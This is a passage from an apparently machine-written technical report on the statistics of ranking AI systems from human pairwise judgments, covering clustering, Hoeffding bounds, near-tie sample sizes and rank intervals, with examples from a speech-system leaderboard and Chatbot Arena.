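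On the toxicity data, accounting for the batches raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 to 2,500 for four of the eight metrics, including accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for three others. Pandita and colleagues tried only a few budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the real increase for accuracy could be from about twofold to tenfold. They ran only the second method on D3code, so the effect of tracking can't be measured on that dataset.

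These experiments test for differences between simulated models on rating data, so the numbers don't transfer directly to pairwise leaderboards. A rater's habit of calling everything toxic affects all of their ratings. Pairwise votes remove this kind of general strictness, because even a rater who dislikes every voice has to choose between two of them, and only tastes that favour one system over another remain. The effect of tracking raters could be smaller in a pairwise study, though the story readers show that it can still be large.

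### Prompt clustering in Chatbot Arena

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that clustering by prompt had almost no effect on standard errors in Chatbot Arena. For pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, Lee calculated standard errors twice, first treating all votes as independent and then allowing votes on the same prompt to be correlated. The median ratio between the two was 1.000, and 99% of the ratios were below 1.001. Lee concludes that many comparisons are inconclusive because of small preference margins rather than correlated votes, and estimates how many judgments they need.

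The result of the check was almost guaranteed, because over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models had a single vote. With one vote per prompt (m = 1), the design effect is 1 + 0 × correlation = 1, whatever the correlation is. The result justifies treating prompts as independent in Chatbot Arena, but not in a study where 20 people judge the same 50 prompts.

Grouping votes by prompt also doesn't account for similarity between votes from the same rater. If someone writes a new prompt for every vote, each vote falls in a separate group, even though the same person's taste affects all of them. Lee did not repeat the calculation by rater. The effect of clustering by rater could also be small in Chatbot Arena, because the average user casts so few votes. But a few people may vote hundreds of times, and the design effect depends heavily on them. Clustering by rater deserves more attention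 in the Indian speech study, where the average rater made about 60 comparisons.

Lee also calculated what would happen if all the votes belonged to one cluster. However many votes people cast, together they would never be worth more than 1/correlation independent votes. With a correlation of 0.001, for example, a million votes would be worth slightly less than 1,000 independent ones.

### Overlapping intervals and the interval for a difference

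Anand and colleagues, like Chatbot Arena, rank one system above another only if the two systems' intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than checking whether the interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. Suppose two scores have independent errors and margins of ±3 points each. Their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 6 points, but the margin for the difference is only √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points. With a gap of 5 points, the intervals overlap even though the interval for the difference, 0.8 to 9.2, excludes zero.

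Scores from the same fit don't have independent errors, so the widths of two intervals aren't enough to work out the margin for the difference. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn against using score intervals to judge differences for this reason. In their example, the first of three images has a fixed score of zero, and the other two scores have variances of 0.431 and 0.683 and a covariance of 0.486. The variance of the difference between those two is

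0.431 + 0.683 − 2 × 0.486 = 0.142

Without the covariance, the variance of the difference between the two scores would be 1.114, and the standard error would be nearly three times too large. The two scores are uncertain mostly because their distance from the first image is uncertain, and that error moves both together. Fixing a different image at zero would change the width of each score's interval but not the interval for the difference between the scores. Since a leaderboard's zero point is a convention, comparisons between systems shouldn't depend on it.

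The bootstrap can produce the right interval if you save the difference between the two systems' scores after each refit and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those differences. Owen did something similar with the Netflix data, in which ratings averaged 3.616 on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays. In ten pigeonhole resamples, the average for each day was slightly biased, but the biases almost cancelled when Owen subtracted one day from the other. The difference was only 0.02 points, but it was about eight times its standard deviation, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

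A leaderboard involves many such tests. If seven systems were equally good, about one of their 21 pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, therefore test every pair and correct for the number of tests. For each system, they then count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, which gives the best and worst rank it could plausibly have. In their simulations with tied systems, these ranges covered the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for ranges taken directly from bootstrap rankings.

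Anand and colleagues call Eleven Labs and Sonic statistically indistinguishable, but that conclusion depends on both the test and the choice of what to resample. The two scores are 5.45 points apart, with margins of ±2 and ±3. If the errors are roughly independent, the margin for the difference is about ±3.6, and the interval runs from 1.8 to 9.1. This interval excludes zero, so Eleven Labs is ahead by this test.

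But those margins probably treat every vote as independent. The average rater made about 20 comparisons involving each of the two systems. If one rater's votes on a system had a correlation of 0.07, the design effect would be about 2.3, and the margin for the difference would grow to ±5.5, just enough for the interval to include zero. The story readers' correlation was about 0.1, but that was for repeated votes on the same two models, and votes against a mix of opponents should be less correlated. The two systems may therefore be too close to separate, but the overlap between their intervals doesn't show that they are. Someone with the released votes could settle this by resampling raters and sentences and calculating the interval for the difference.

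## Why the order settles before the scores

Ranking two systems requires only the sign of the difference between them, while scoring them also requires its size. *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*, a chapter in a 2007 textbook by Ho, Zhao and Jia, illustrates this with two boxes, one in each hand. Almost anyone can tell which box is heavier, even if the weights are close, but estimating the difference in weight is hard.

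A study's estimate of how strongly raters prefer one option to another can be far off and still put the two in the right order. If raters truly prefer A to B 55% of the time, estimates of 51% and 62% both put A first, and only an estimate below 50% gets the order wrong. As judgments accumulate, the estimates from repeated studies cluster more tightly around 55%, and the share below 50% shrinks much faster than their spread does.

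### The Hoeffding bound

Suppose a study collects n independent judgments, each from a new rater on a new prompt. Let yᵢ be 1 if judgment i favours A and 0 if it favours B, and let the true rate of preference for A be ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. Let dᵢ = ½ + δ − yᵢ be the amount by which judgment i falls short of the true rate. The study fails to put A ahead when the average of the yᵢ is ½ or less, or equivalently when Σdᵢ ≥ nδ. Four steps give an upper bound on the probability of this failure.

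1. Take any positive number s. The quantity exp(s(Σdᵢ − nδ)) is at least 1 whenever the study fails and is never negative, so its average is at least the probability of failure.
2. Because the judgments are independent, that average splits into a product: exp(−snδ) multiplied by n copies of the average of exp(sdᵢ).
3. Each dᵢ averages zero and can take only two values, which are 1 apart. A lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding shows that the average of exp(sdᵢ) is then at most exp(s²/8). The whole bound becomes exp(n(s²/8 − sδ)).
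4. Choosing s = 4δ makes this as small as possible.

The result is

P(wrong order) ≤ exp(−2nδ²)

The number of judgments, n, is in the exponent of the bound on the chance of a wrong order, so each additional batch of the same size divides the bound by the same factor. The 95% interval for the preference rate is about ±0.98/√n, which shrinks much more slowly. The table compares the interval with the chance of a wrong order for a true rate of 55%, using a normal approximation for that chance rather than the bound.

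| Judgments | 95% interval, in percentage points | Chance of the wrong order | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | 16% | 61% |
| 400 | ±4.9 | 2.3% | 14% |
| 900 | ±3.3 | 0.13% | 1.1% |
| 1,600 | ±2.45 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

Going from 400 to 1,600 judgments only halves the width of the confidence interval, but it makes a wrong order about 700 times less likely. The bound on the probability of a wrong order is always several times higher than the actual probability, but the two fall at nearly the same rate. The bound falls by a factor of ten with every 460 extra judgments, whereas making the interval ten times narrower takes 100 times as many judgments.

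It takes fewer judgments to get the order right than to show that it is right. With 400 judgments, A comes out ahead in nearly 98% of studies, but the interval excludes 50% in only about half of them. Someone who sees just one of these studies often can't tell that its order is correct.

### The gaps between the speech systems

When Anand and colleagues ranked seven speech systems with about 100 raters, the 95% intervals for the scores averaged 21.47 points wide. Such an interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the typical standard error was about 5.5 points. If the scores' errors were independent and equal in size, the difference between two scores would have a standard error √2 times as large, or about 7.7 points.

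This is an approximation, because the real errors are neither equal nor independent, but it shows how differently the gaps on the leaderboard respond to more data. The next table treats the gaps on the full leaderboard as the true ones.

| Judgments, relative to the 100-rater sample | Mean interval width | Chance of reversing Eleven Labs and Sonic (5.45 points apart) | Chance of reversing two systems 28 points apart | Mean rho |
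|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 42.9 | 36% | 3.5% | 0.984 |
| The same | 21.5 | 24% | 0.02% | 0.991 |
| 4 times | 10.7 | 8% | almost 0 | 0.997 |
| 16 times | 5.4 | 0.2% | almost 0 | above 0.999 |

A sample of 100 raters should almost never reverse any neighbours in the ranking except Eleven Labs and Sonic. It should reverse those two about a quarter of the time, but each swap lowers rho by only 0.036, so the average drop is about 0.009.

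A stricter target, such as the exact order of all seven systems in 95% of samples, would require Eleven Labs to rank above Sonic at least that often. By the same approximation, the average interval would have to shrink to about 9 points, so the order would settle only after more than five times as many judgments.

### Ordinal optimization

Engineers developed the general theory, called ordinal optimization, for computer simulations of factories, queues and communication networks, where they often have to choose among many designs. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, trace it to Ho and colleagues, who observed in 1992 that finding the order of several averages takes less time than estimating the averages themselves. Dai proved in 1996 that the chance of picking the wrong design falls exponentially under fairly general conditions.

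Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, worked out the exponential rate at which the chance of picking a wrong design falls, for data that need not be normally distributed and for designs with unequal numbers of samples. That chance is at least the chance that the most threatening rival beats the best design, and at most that chance multiplied by the number of rivals. The multiplier stays fixed as the data grow, so the most threatening rival alone determines the rate.

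Much the same reasoning applies to a full ranking, which can be wrong only if it reverses at least one pair of systems that are adjacent in the true order. The chance of any error is therefore at most the sum of the chances of reversing each adjacent pair. With enough data, the closest pair accounts for nearly all of that sum. In the speech study, the closest pair is Eleven Labs and Sonic, so the exact order settles when there is enough data to rank those two reliably.

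The 2004 paper also gives a sample size for pass-or-fail data. Let d be the number of systems, and suppose the best one's failure rate is at least δ below every other system's. To keep the chance of picking a wrong system below ε, it is enough to divide this many trials equally among them:

n = d × ln((d − 1)/ε) / (−ln(1 − δ²))

For seven systems and a difference of 0.1 in failure rates, 3,335 trials keep the chance of a wrong choice below 5%, and 4,939 keep it below 0.5%. Making the error limit ten times stricter therefore takes 48% more trials, while halving the difference to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number needed. The formula applies to systems that raters judge one at a time, so it doesn't give the number of trials a pairwise study needs, but the Hoeffding bound shows the same pattern.

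Rules like this one require a planner to know the smallest difference in advance. If a pilot study suggests that people prefer A 55% of the time, 1,600 judgments would appear to leave only a 0.003% chance of a wrong order. If the true rate is 52%, the chance is 5.5%. Glynn and Juneja showed in 2015 that the problem can be much worse for measurements with no upper limit, such as waiting times. Without further restrictions on the data, any method that always keeps the error below a chosen level needs, on average, an infinite number of samples. Preference judgments avoid this problem because they can only be 0 or 1.

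### Crowded leaderboards

The exponential argument works best when there are few systems and clear gaps between them. In *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021) studied the ranking of many systems under the Bradley–Terry model. They derived the minimax rate, which is how fast the worst-case error of the best possible method falls. They measured error as the number of pairs in the wrong order divided by the number of systems.

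In their setting, each pair of systems has a probability p of being compared. Raters make L comparisons of each chosen pair, and neighbouring scores differ by at least β. When β isn't too small relative to the number of systems, the result depends on the product Lpβ:

- If Lpβ is above 1, the ranking error falls exponentially as Lpβ grows.
- If Lpβ is below 1, the ranking error falls only as 1/√(Lpβ), up to a maximum set by the number of systems.

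When the data are noisy, a system's estimated score can drift past several neighbours, and the number it passes is roughly the error divided by the gap between neighbouring scores. Halving the error halves that number, so the order improves no faster than the scores. Once the error is smaller than the gap, a system can usually pass only one neighbour. Even that soon becomes rare, whereas the error in the scores never falls exponentially.

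A hypothetical leaderboard of 50 systems with evenly spaced scores illustrates the change. It has 1,225 pairs of systems, and the errors in their score differences are normally distributed.

| Judgments, relative to the first row | Standard error of a difference, divided by the gap between neighbours | Expected number of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 2 | 27 |
| 16 | 1 | 9 |
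| 64 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

The standard error halves from each row to the next. The number of wrong pairs falls by a little more than half at first, but by a factor of several hundred in the last step.

As a leaderboard grows, it tends to move toward the top of this table. The seven speech systems span 323 points, so neighbours are 54 points apart on average. Fifty systems across the same range would be 6.6 points apart on average. Keeping the errors as small relative to the gaps would take about 67 times as many judgments per system.

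The gap between the closest pair shrinks even faster. If the top and bottom scores are fixed and the others fall at random between them, the smallest gap averages the full range divided by the square of the number of gaps. That is about 9 points for seven systems, not far from the actual 5.45, and 0.13 points for 50 systems. With 50 systems, getting the exact order is practically impossible, although rho can still be very high. In the third row of the table, rho would be above 0.99 even with about nine pairs in the wrong order.

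Chen and colleagues assume for their result that the scores are roughly evenly spaced, but the speech systems' scores aren't. For uneven scores, they conjecture that the error is a sum over all pairs, in which each pair's contribution falls exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the square of the pair's score gap. This describes the speech leaderboard better. Most of its 21 pairs contribute almost nothing even in small samples, while the pair of Eleven Labs and Sonic still contributes in much larger ones.

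The theory also shows which comparisons help most with the order. Chen and colleagues give an example of four players with scores of 201, 200, 199 and 0, in which the top two never meet. Both will beat the last player every time, so those games can't be used to tell which is better. Games against the third player can, because the second player loses more of them than the first does.

A milder version of this affects the speech study. Indic F5, by far the weakest system, took part in 37% of all comparisons. The fitted scores predict that raters would prefer Eleven Labs to Indic F5 80.9% of the time and Sonic to it 80.4% of the time. Ranking Eleven Labs against Sonic from the difference between these rates takes far more judgments than comparing the two directly. A study meant to settle the order at the top should concentrate its comparisons there once the weak systems are clearly behind.

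Ordinary leaderboard software seems adequate for fitting the scores. In simulations with 1,000 players, the standard maximum-likelihood fit ranked them about as accurately as a more complex method that Chen and colleagues had proved optimal.

### Verdicts on AI judges

A yes-or-no verdict also depends on the sign of a difference, and a test of AI judges shows how quickly such verdicts can settle. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) test when a language model can replace one of the people who label a dataset. They repeatedly resample the items and draw three human labels for each, then replace one label with the model's and measure how much agreement changes. The model passes if agreement almost certainly doesn't fall by more than a tenth of the humans' own disagreement.

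Omar and colleagues first simulated models that were truly better or worse than the human annotators. The better models passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. The worse models passed less than 5% of the time at every size. Doubling the number of items from 100 to 200 cut wrong rejections of better models sixfold, from 12% to 2%, whereas under the square-root rule it narrows an interval by only 29%.

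The researchers then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. For each model that passed with 300 items, they looked for the smallest number of items that would still have produced a pass. The average was 115, and the verdicts often stabilized at around 100. If the measured agreement follows the square-root rule, its interval is still about 1.6 times as wide at 115 items as at 300.

This evidence is weaker than the simulations because the smaller samples came from the same 300 items that supplied the reference verdict, and the average excludes models that failed with 300 items. The verdict is also stricter than a check of whether agreement rose or fell. In four cases, replacing a human label left agreement the same or higher, but the model still failed because the result was too uncertain. Omar and colleagues prove that the test's probability of reaching the right verdict approaches certainty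 as the number of items grows, except when the change in agreement exactly equals the allowance.

### Exact ties and shared errors

When people like two systems equally well, δ = 0, and the Hoeffding bound on the probability of a reversed order is 1 for any number of judgments. More judgments can make the scores as precise as needed, but a repeat of the study would still reverse the order about half the time.

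The argument also requires independent judgments. Shin, Broadie and Zeevi, in *Tractable Sampling Strategies for Ordinal Optimization*, note that most research in the field assumes independence both within each system's samples and between systems. That assumption is realistic for computer simulations, which can use fresh random numbers for every run, but in a human study many judgments share a rater or a prompt.

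If a difficult sentence makes two speech systems sound equally bad, the effect cancels when a rater compares them. Dai and Chen (1996), in *The effect of correlation on ordinal comparison of discrete event dynamic systems*, found that correlation between systems strongly affects how quickly their order emerges. Errors harm the ranking when they favour one system over the other and recur in many judgments.

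Suppose the true preference rate is 55% in the earlier invented study, where 20 raters judge the same 50 prompts. With 1,000 independent judgments, the chance of a wrong order would be 0.08%. Because the judgments share raters and prompts, the standard error is 0.041 and the chance is about 11%. Repeating the judgments with the same raters and prompts can't bring the chance of a wrong order below about 10%, because the choice of raters and prompts alone produces a standard error of 0.039. The chance resumes its exponential fall only if the study adds both raters and prompts.

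The speech study may show signs of such errors. With five systems and about 200 raters, intervals averaged 17.36 points wide. Halving the judgments should have widened them to about 24.6 points, which implies a standard error of 8.9 for the difference between two systems. Even if the five systems included Eleven Labs and Sonic, samples of that size should have reversed the pair only 27% of the time. Mean rho would then have been about 0.97, so 100 raters, rather than 200, should have been enough to meet the 0.95 target.

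Even a random order for that pair would leave mean rho at 0.95, so the smaller samples probably reversed some systems that were at least 28 points apart. Differences in raters' tastes or chance differences in the mix of languages could cause such reversals, and intervals from resampling single judgments would miss both effects. Anand and colleagues don't say how many samples they drew at each size. If they drew only a few, one or two chance swaps could also have kept rho below the target.

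### The choice of thresholds

Even if all the premises hold, whether the order settles before the scores can depend on the thresholds chosen. Both settle gradually, so each needs a threshold for when it is good enough, and rho and interval width have no common unit for setting the two thresholds equally.

If the researchers had counted scores as precise once the average interval was 20 points wide, the order would have settled first for seven systems, but the scores would have settled first for five. By the square-root rule, the scores for seven systems would have reached that width with about 115 raters, just after the order met its target at about 100. The scores for five systems would have reached it with about 150 raters, well before the order met its target at about 200. With a threshold of 25 points, the scores would have settled first in both cases.

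A fairer comparison measures both the order and the scores relative to the preference margin δ, the distance of the preference rate from 50%. With independent judgments, a study needs about 1/δ² of them to get the order right 98% of the time. Estimating δ to within half its value with 95% confidence takes 3.8/δ², and estimating it to within a fifth takes 24/δ². The ratios between these counts are the same for any small margin. When people prefer A 55% of the time, about 400 judgments will usually show which system is better, but estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600.

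## Near-ties and the number of judgments they need

To rank every system correctly, a study needs enough judgments to separate the closest pair. The number of judgments a pair needs is inversely proportional to the square of its preference margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number. One near-tie can therefore need more judgments than all the other neighbouring pairs combined.

### The sample-size formula

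Suppose a study collects n independent judgments on two systems, and the true rate at which raters prefer the better one is ½ + δ. The planner allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference if the systems are equally good, and requires a 90% chance, called the power, of detecting the difference if the margin is δ. The number of judgments follows in four steps.

1. A single vote has a variance of about ¼, so the estimated preference rate has a standard error of about 1/(2√n).
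2. To keep false alarms at 5%, the study reports a difference only if the estimate is at least z₁ = 1.96 standard errors away from ½.
3. The estimates centre on ½ + δ, and 90% of them lie above a point z₂ = 1.28 standard errors below that centre.
4. That point has to reach the threshold from step 2, so δ must be at least (z₁ + z₂)/(2√n).

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²) = 2.63/δ²

| Margin δ | Preference rate | Judgments for 90% power | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for the right order in about 98% of studies |
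|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 66 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 263 | 196 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1,051 | 785 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 26,300 | 19,600 | 10,000 |

Accepting 80% power instead of 90% saves only a quarter of the judgments, so the margin matters much more than the exact power.

The formula counts only decisive votes, meaning those that pick a winner. In the Chatbot Arena data that Lee analysed, the median tie rate was 11% for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21% for those with margins of 0.10 or less. At a tie rate of 21%, getting 1,051 decisive votes takes about 1,330 judgments.

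### From leaderboard points to judgments

On an Elo-like scale, a gap of g points corresponds to a margin of

δ = 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)) − ½

For small gaps, this is about 0.00144 per point, so the number of judgments needed is roughly 1.27 million divided by the square of the gap. The next table applies the exact conversion to the speech leaderboard of Anand and colleagues, treating the published gaps as the true ones.

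| Neighbouring systems | Gap in points | Margin | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Eleven Labs | 72.25 | 0.103 | 250 |
| Eleven Labs and Sonic | 5.45 | 0.008 | 42,700 |
| Sonic and Bulbul | 28.92 | 0.042 | 1,520 |
| Bulbul and Speech 2.8 HD | 27.97 | 0.040 | 1,630 |
| Speech 2.8 HD and GPT-4o-mini | 51.18 | 0.073 | 490 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Indic F5 | 137.01 | 0.188 | 75 |

Separating Eleven Labs from Sonic takes more than ten times as many judgments as separating the other five pairs combined. If those two were left tied, about 4,000 direct judgments could settle the rest of the order, provided the votes were independent. Shared raters and sentences raise all of these numbers.

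A balanced study, which compares every pair equally often, uses most of its judgments on pairs whose order is already clear. With seven systems of similar strength, indirect comparisons in a Bradley–Terry fit to balanced data reduce the variance of each score difference to 2/7 of what the direct comparisons alone would give. Separating two systems 5.45 points apart would then take about 12,200 judgments for each of the 21 pairs, or 256,000 in total. Comparing only Eleven Labs with Sonic would take 42,700. Anand and colleagues' leaderboard is based on about 114,000.

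This is the reason to choose pairs adaptively, as *Fewer Battles, More Gain* proposes for chatbot leaderboards. Its algorithm uses the results so far to select the most informative pairs of models instead of drawing them at random.

### Near-ties in public preference data

Lee applied the sample-size formula to votes from Chatbot Arena and to human experts' judgments from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions.

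| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin, all pairs | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Judgments needed at that margin | 26 | 32 |
| Pairs with margins of 0.10 or less | 6 (17.6%) | 3 (20%) |
| Median margin of those pairs | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Judgments needed at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

Half of the 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes need no more than 26 judgments, while a minority need hundreds. These figures support only a narrower version of Lee's claim that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than studies usually collect. Near-ties may be more common elsewhere. In BigCodeArena, where people compare programs and can run them before voting, 27 of 66 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less.

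In the table, the median margin is smaller on MT-Bench and near-ties are slightly more common. This doesn't support Lee's other argument, that curated prompts produce larger margins and MT-Bench would therefore need fewer judgments to separate models. However, MT-Bench does better in a separate comparison at equal budgets of 50 and 100 judgments.

Lee's explanation is that preferences vary about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench. This difference is weak evidence for curation because the two datasets have different numbers of votes per prompt. Nearly every Arena prompt has only one vote for a given pair of models, so its win rate is either 0 or 1. The variance of these values depends only on the overall win rate, not on how much the prompts differ. MT-Bench has several votes per question, and averaging them lowers the variance even if the questions differ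 just as much.

### Allocating judgments across prompt types

If some types of prompt separate two systems better than others, a study might save judgments by concentrating on those types. Lee proved a limit on how much this can help. Suppose type i makes up a share wᵢ of all prompts, has a margin of δᵢ and receives Nᵢ of the study's B judgments. Each judgment supplies evidence roughly in proportion to δᵢ², so the total is proportional to

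Σ Nᵢδᵢ² = Σ (Nᵢ/wᵢ) × wᵢδᵢ²

Lee holds the overall signal, Σ wᵢδᵢ², fixed and considers the least favourable way to distribute it among the types. The worst case puts all of it on the type with the smallest Nᵢ/wᵢ, the one the study has sampled least relative to its share. Allocating judgments in proportion to the shares makes this ratio equal for every type, which gives the best worst-case guarantee up to constant factors.

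In an invented example, a study has 1,000 judgments and ten equally common prompt types. The table gives Σ Nᵢδᵢ² for three allocations.

| Allocation | Margin of 0.05 on every type | Margin of 0.158 on one type, zero on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 judgments on each type | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All 1,000 on the informative type | 2.5 | 25 |
| All 1,000 on another type | 2.5 | 0 |

How judgments are allocated across prompt types doesn't matter when the signal is spread evenly, because every judgment is equally informative. If only one type contains any signal, concentrating the judgments on it cuts the number needed by a factor of ten, but concentrating them on the wrong type provides no information about which system is better.

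Lee tested a two-stage method for finding the informative types. It collects a few judgments on every type, then collects the rest only on the types with the largest apparent margins. In simulations, this helped when the signal was concentrated and hurt when it was spread evenly. When Lee replayed existing votes, the method gave no average improvement on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are close to the 5% expected when there is no difference to find, so the gain has little practical value.

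The theorem concerns detecting that two systems differ, but a leaderboard must show which one is better overall. Because δᵢ² ignores the sign, a system that beats another on news and loses to it equally often on poetry provides plenty of evidence of a difference, even though the two are tied overall. A study that concentrates on some prompt types also has to reweight its results to the intended mix before ranking the systems.

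### Selecting informative prompts

Lee's theorem compares allocations across broad types, but a researcher can also choose individual prompts by looking at the outputs before anyone votes. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this for pairs of language models. They estimated how different the two models' answers were from the probabilities each model assigned to its own words, then showed raters the most different pairs first.

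When two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 were compared, the top 20% of prompts produced 55% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22%. The method worked less well for models from different families. In comparisons of Flan-T5 with Dolly, using one measure of difference reduced ties by 10%, while using the other increased them by 1%.

Reducing ties saves fewer judgments than these percentages suggest. If 21% of votes are ties, cutting ties by 55% raises the share of decisive votes from 79% to 90%, which reduces the number of judgments needed by about 13%. The saving is larger if the chosen prompts also have larger margins.

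Boubdir and colleagues also report that their ordering of prompts put the right model ahead early, while random orderings often had the wrong model ahead after 30% of the data. For Dolly, however, the "right" model led by only 5.6 points on the full data. Establishing a gap that small would take about 40,000 judgments, far more than a few hundred prompts with up to ten raters each could provide. The paper's error margins for the final scores reflect only the order of the votes.

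Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tested selection on many systems at once in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, using data from an annual machine translation competition. They scored each source text by how much the systems' translations differed, how much automatic quality scores varied between systems, or how well a model from educational testing predicted the text would separate strong systems from weak ones. Choosing the texts with the most diverse translations worked best. The selected texts gave the same ranking as random ones with about 70% of the human annotations, although some selection methods were only slightly better than random selection.

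Reducing the number of judgments by 30% is useful, but it is equivalent to making every margin about 20% larger. Separating Eleven Labs from Sonic would still take about 30,000 judgments, down from 42,700.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports larger savings from a different approach. The method uses plentiful AI ratings to learn how prompts and systems relate, then a small set of human ratings to align the results with human preferences. It recovered the rankings within categories of prompts with as little as 10% of the human annotations. It assumes that the same few underlying skills explain both the human and the AI ratings. Its standard intervals also treat what it learned from the AI ratings as exact, though the paper offers a bootstrap that accounts for errors in it. Near-ties are hard for this approach because a small difference between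 human and AI preferences can exceed the margin between two systems.

### Dropping a few votes

One way to test whether first place is a near-tie is to find how few votes need to be removed to change the leader. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for several public leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Trying every small set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the votes that most supported the leader and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. They confirmed every reported reversal by refitting, but their search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

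| Leaderboard | Who judged | Votes dropped to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

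In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model (ranked 43rd and 45th). Such upsets have the most influence because a Bradley–Terry fit responds to how far a result differs from the expected one. A loss to an equal is half a win less than expected, while a loss to a far weaker model is almost a whole win less.

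These are worst cases, and random losses of data would do much less harm. In a 57,477-vote study of two systems, a lead of 1.96 standard errors is about 470 votes. Dropping slightly more than 470 of the leader's votes, or 0.8% of the total, would reverse a statistically significant result. Dropping a random 0.8% would remove votes from both sides almost equally and hardly change the lead. A small percentage is not alarming by itself in a large study, but a reversal after dropping only two votes means that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied.

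Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but the top two models on MT-Bench were GPT-4 and Claude, from different companies, while the top two in Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model. MT-Bench also has only six models, so its top models are less likely to be close in score. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the robustness comes from better votes and how much from a larger gap between the top models.

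Someone publishing a leaderboard can still use the check to find influential votes and read the prompts behind them. If removing a handful of those votes changes the winner, the top two should share first place.

### Reporting an unresolved order

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, call the order of two systems "statistically resolved" if the interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. The unresolved pairs determine the width of each system's rank interval, the range of ranks it could plausibly have.

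The comparisons behind a rank interval depend on each other because they share systems and votes. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) points out that separate intervals for each comparison therefore do not guarantee a whole leaderboard. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which is valid under any dependence. For each system, they sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With K tests at level α, the smallest must be below α/K, the next below α/(K − 1), and so on until one fails.

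The correction increases the number of judgments needed to resolve near-ties. To find the best possible rank for Sonic, an analyst tests whether each of the other six systems is better, at a total significance level of 0.025. The test for Gemini is easily significant, which leaves five systems, so the test for Eleven Labs needs a p-value below 0.025/5 = 0.005. Achieving this with 90% power takes about 60,500 judgments, compared with 42,700 without the correction.

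Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 45 models from Arena, each with more than 2,000 comparisons. These are the top eight.

| Model | Score | Rank by score | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1126 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 1083 | 2 | 2–7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1081 | 3 | 2–7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 1078 | 4 | 2–8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1077 | 5 | 2–8 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1074 | 6 | 2–8 |
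| Llama 4 Maverick experimental | 1070 | 7 | 2–8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1064 | 8 | 4–8 |

First place is settled, but the second-place model could rank as low as seventh. About half of the 45 intervals matched the rank spreads that Arena publishes, and most of the others were wider.

The table also shows why tied groups don't always work. The data rank o3 above Gemini 2.5 Flash but don't separate DeepSeek R1 from either. Putting all three in one group would hide the difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and splitting them would imply a difference the data don't support. Rank intervals avoid this problem. In the speech study, the near-tie involves only two systems, so a tied group conveys the same information as a rank interval of 2–3 for each.

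A rank interval depends on what the analyst treats as a sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 language models on a test covering 57 school and university subjects. Each model had only one possible rank when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the subjects as a sample, the intervals overlapped and three models could have been fourth.

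They also suggest setting an indifference margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter in practice. The test is then whether one system is better by more than that margin. In their example, models within 2 percentage points of each other count as equivalent. An analyst should choose the margin in advance or from a separate part of the data, and do the same when dropping prompts that fail to separate the systems. Using the same votes to choose prompts and to rank systems makes the differences look more certain than they are.

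### Planning from a pilot

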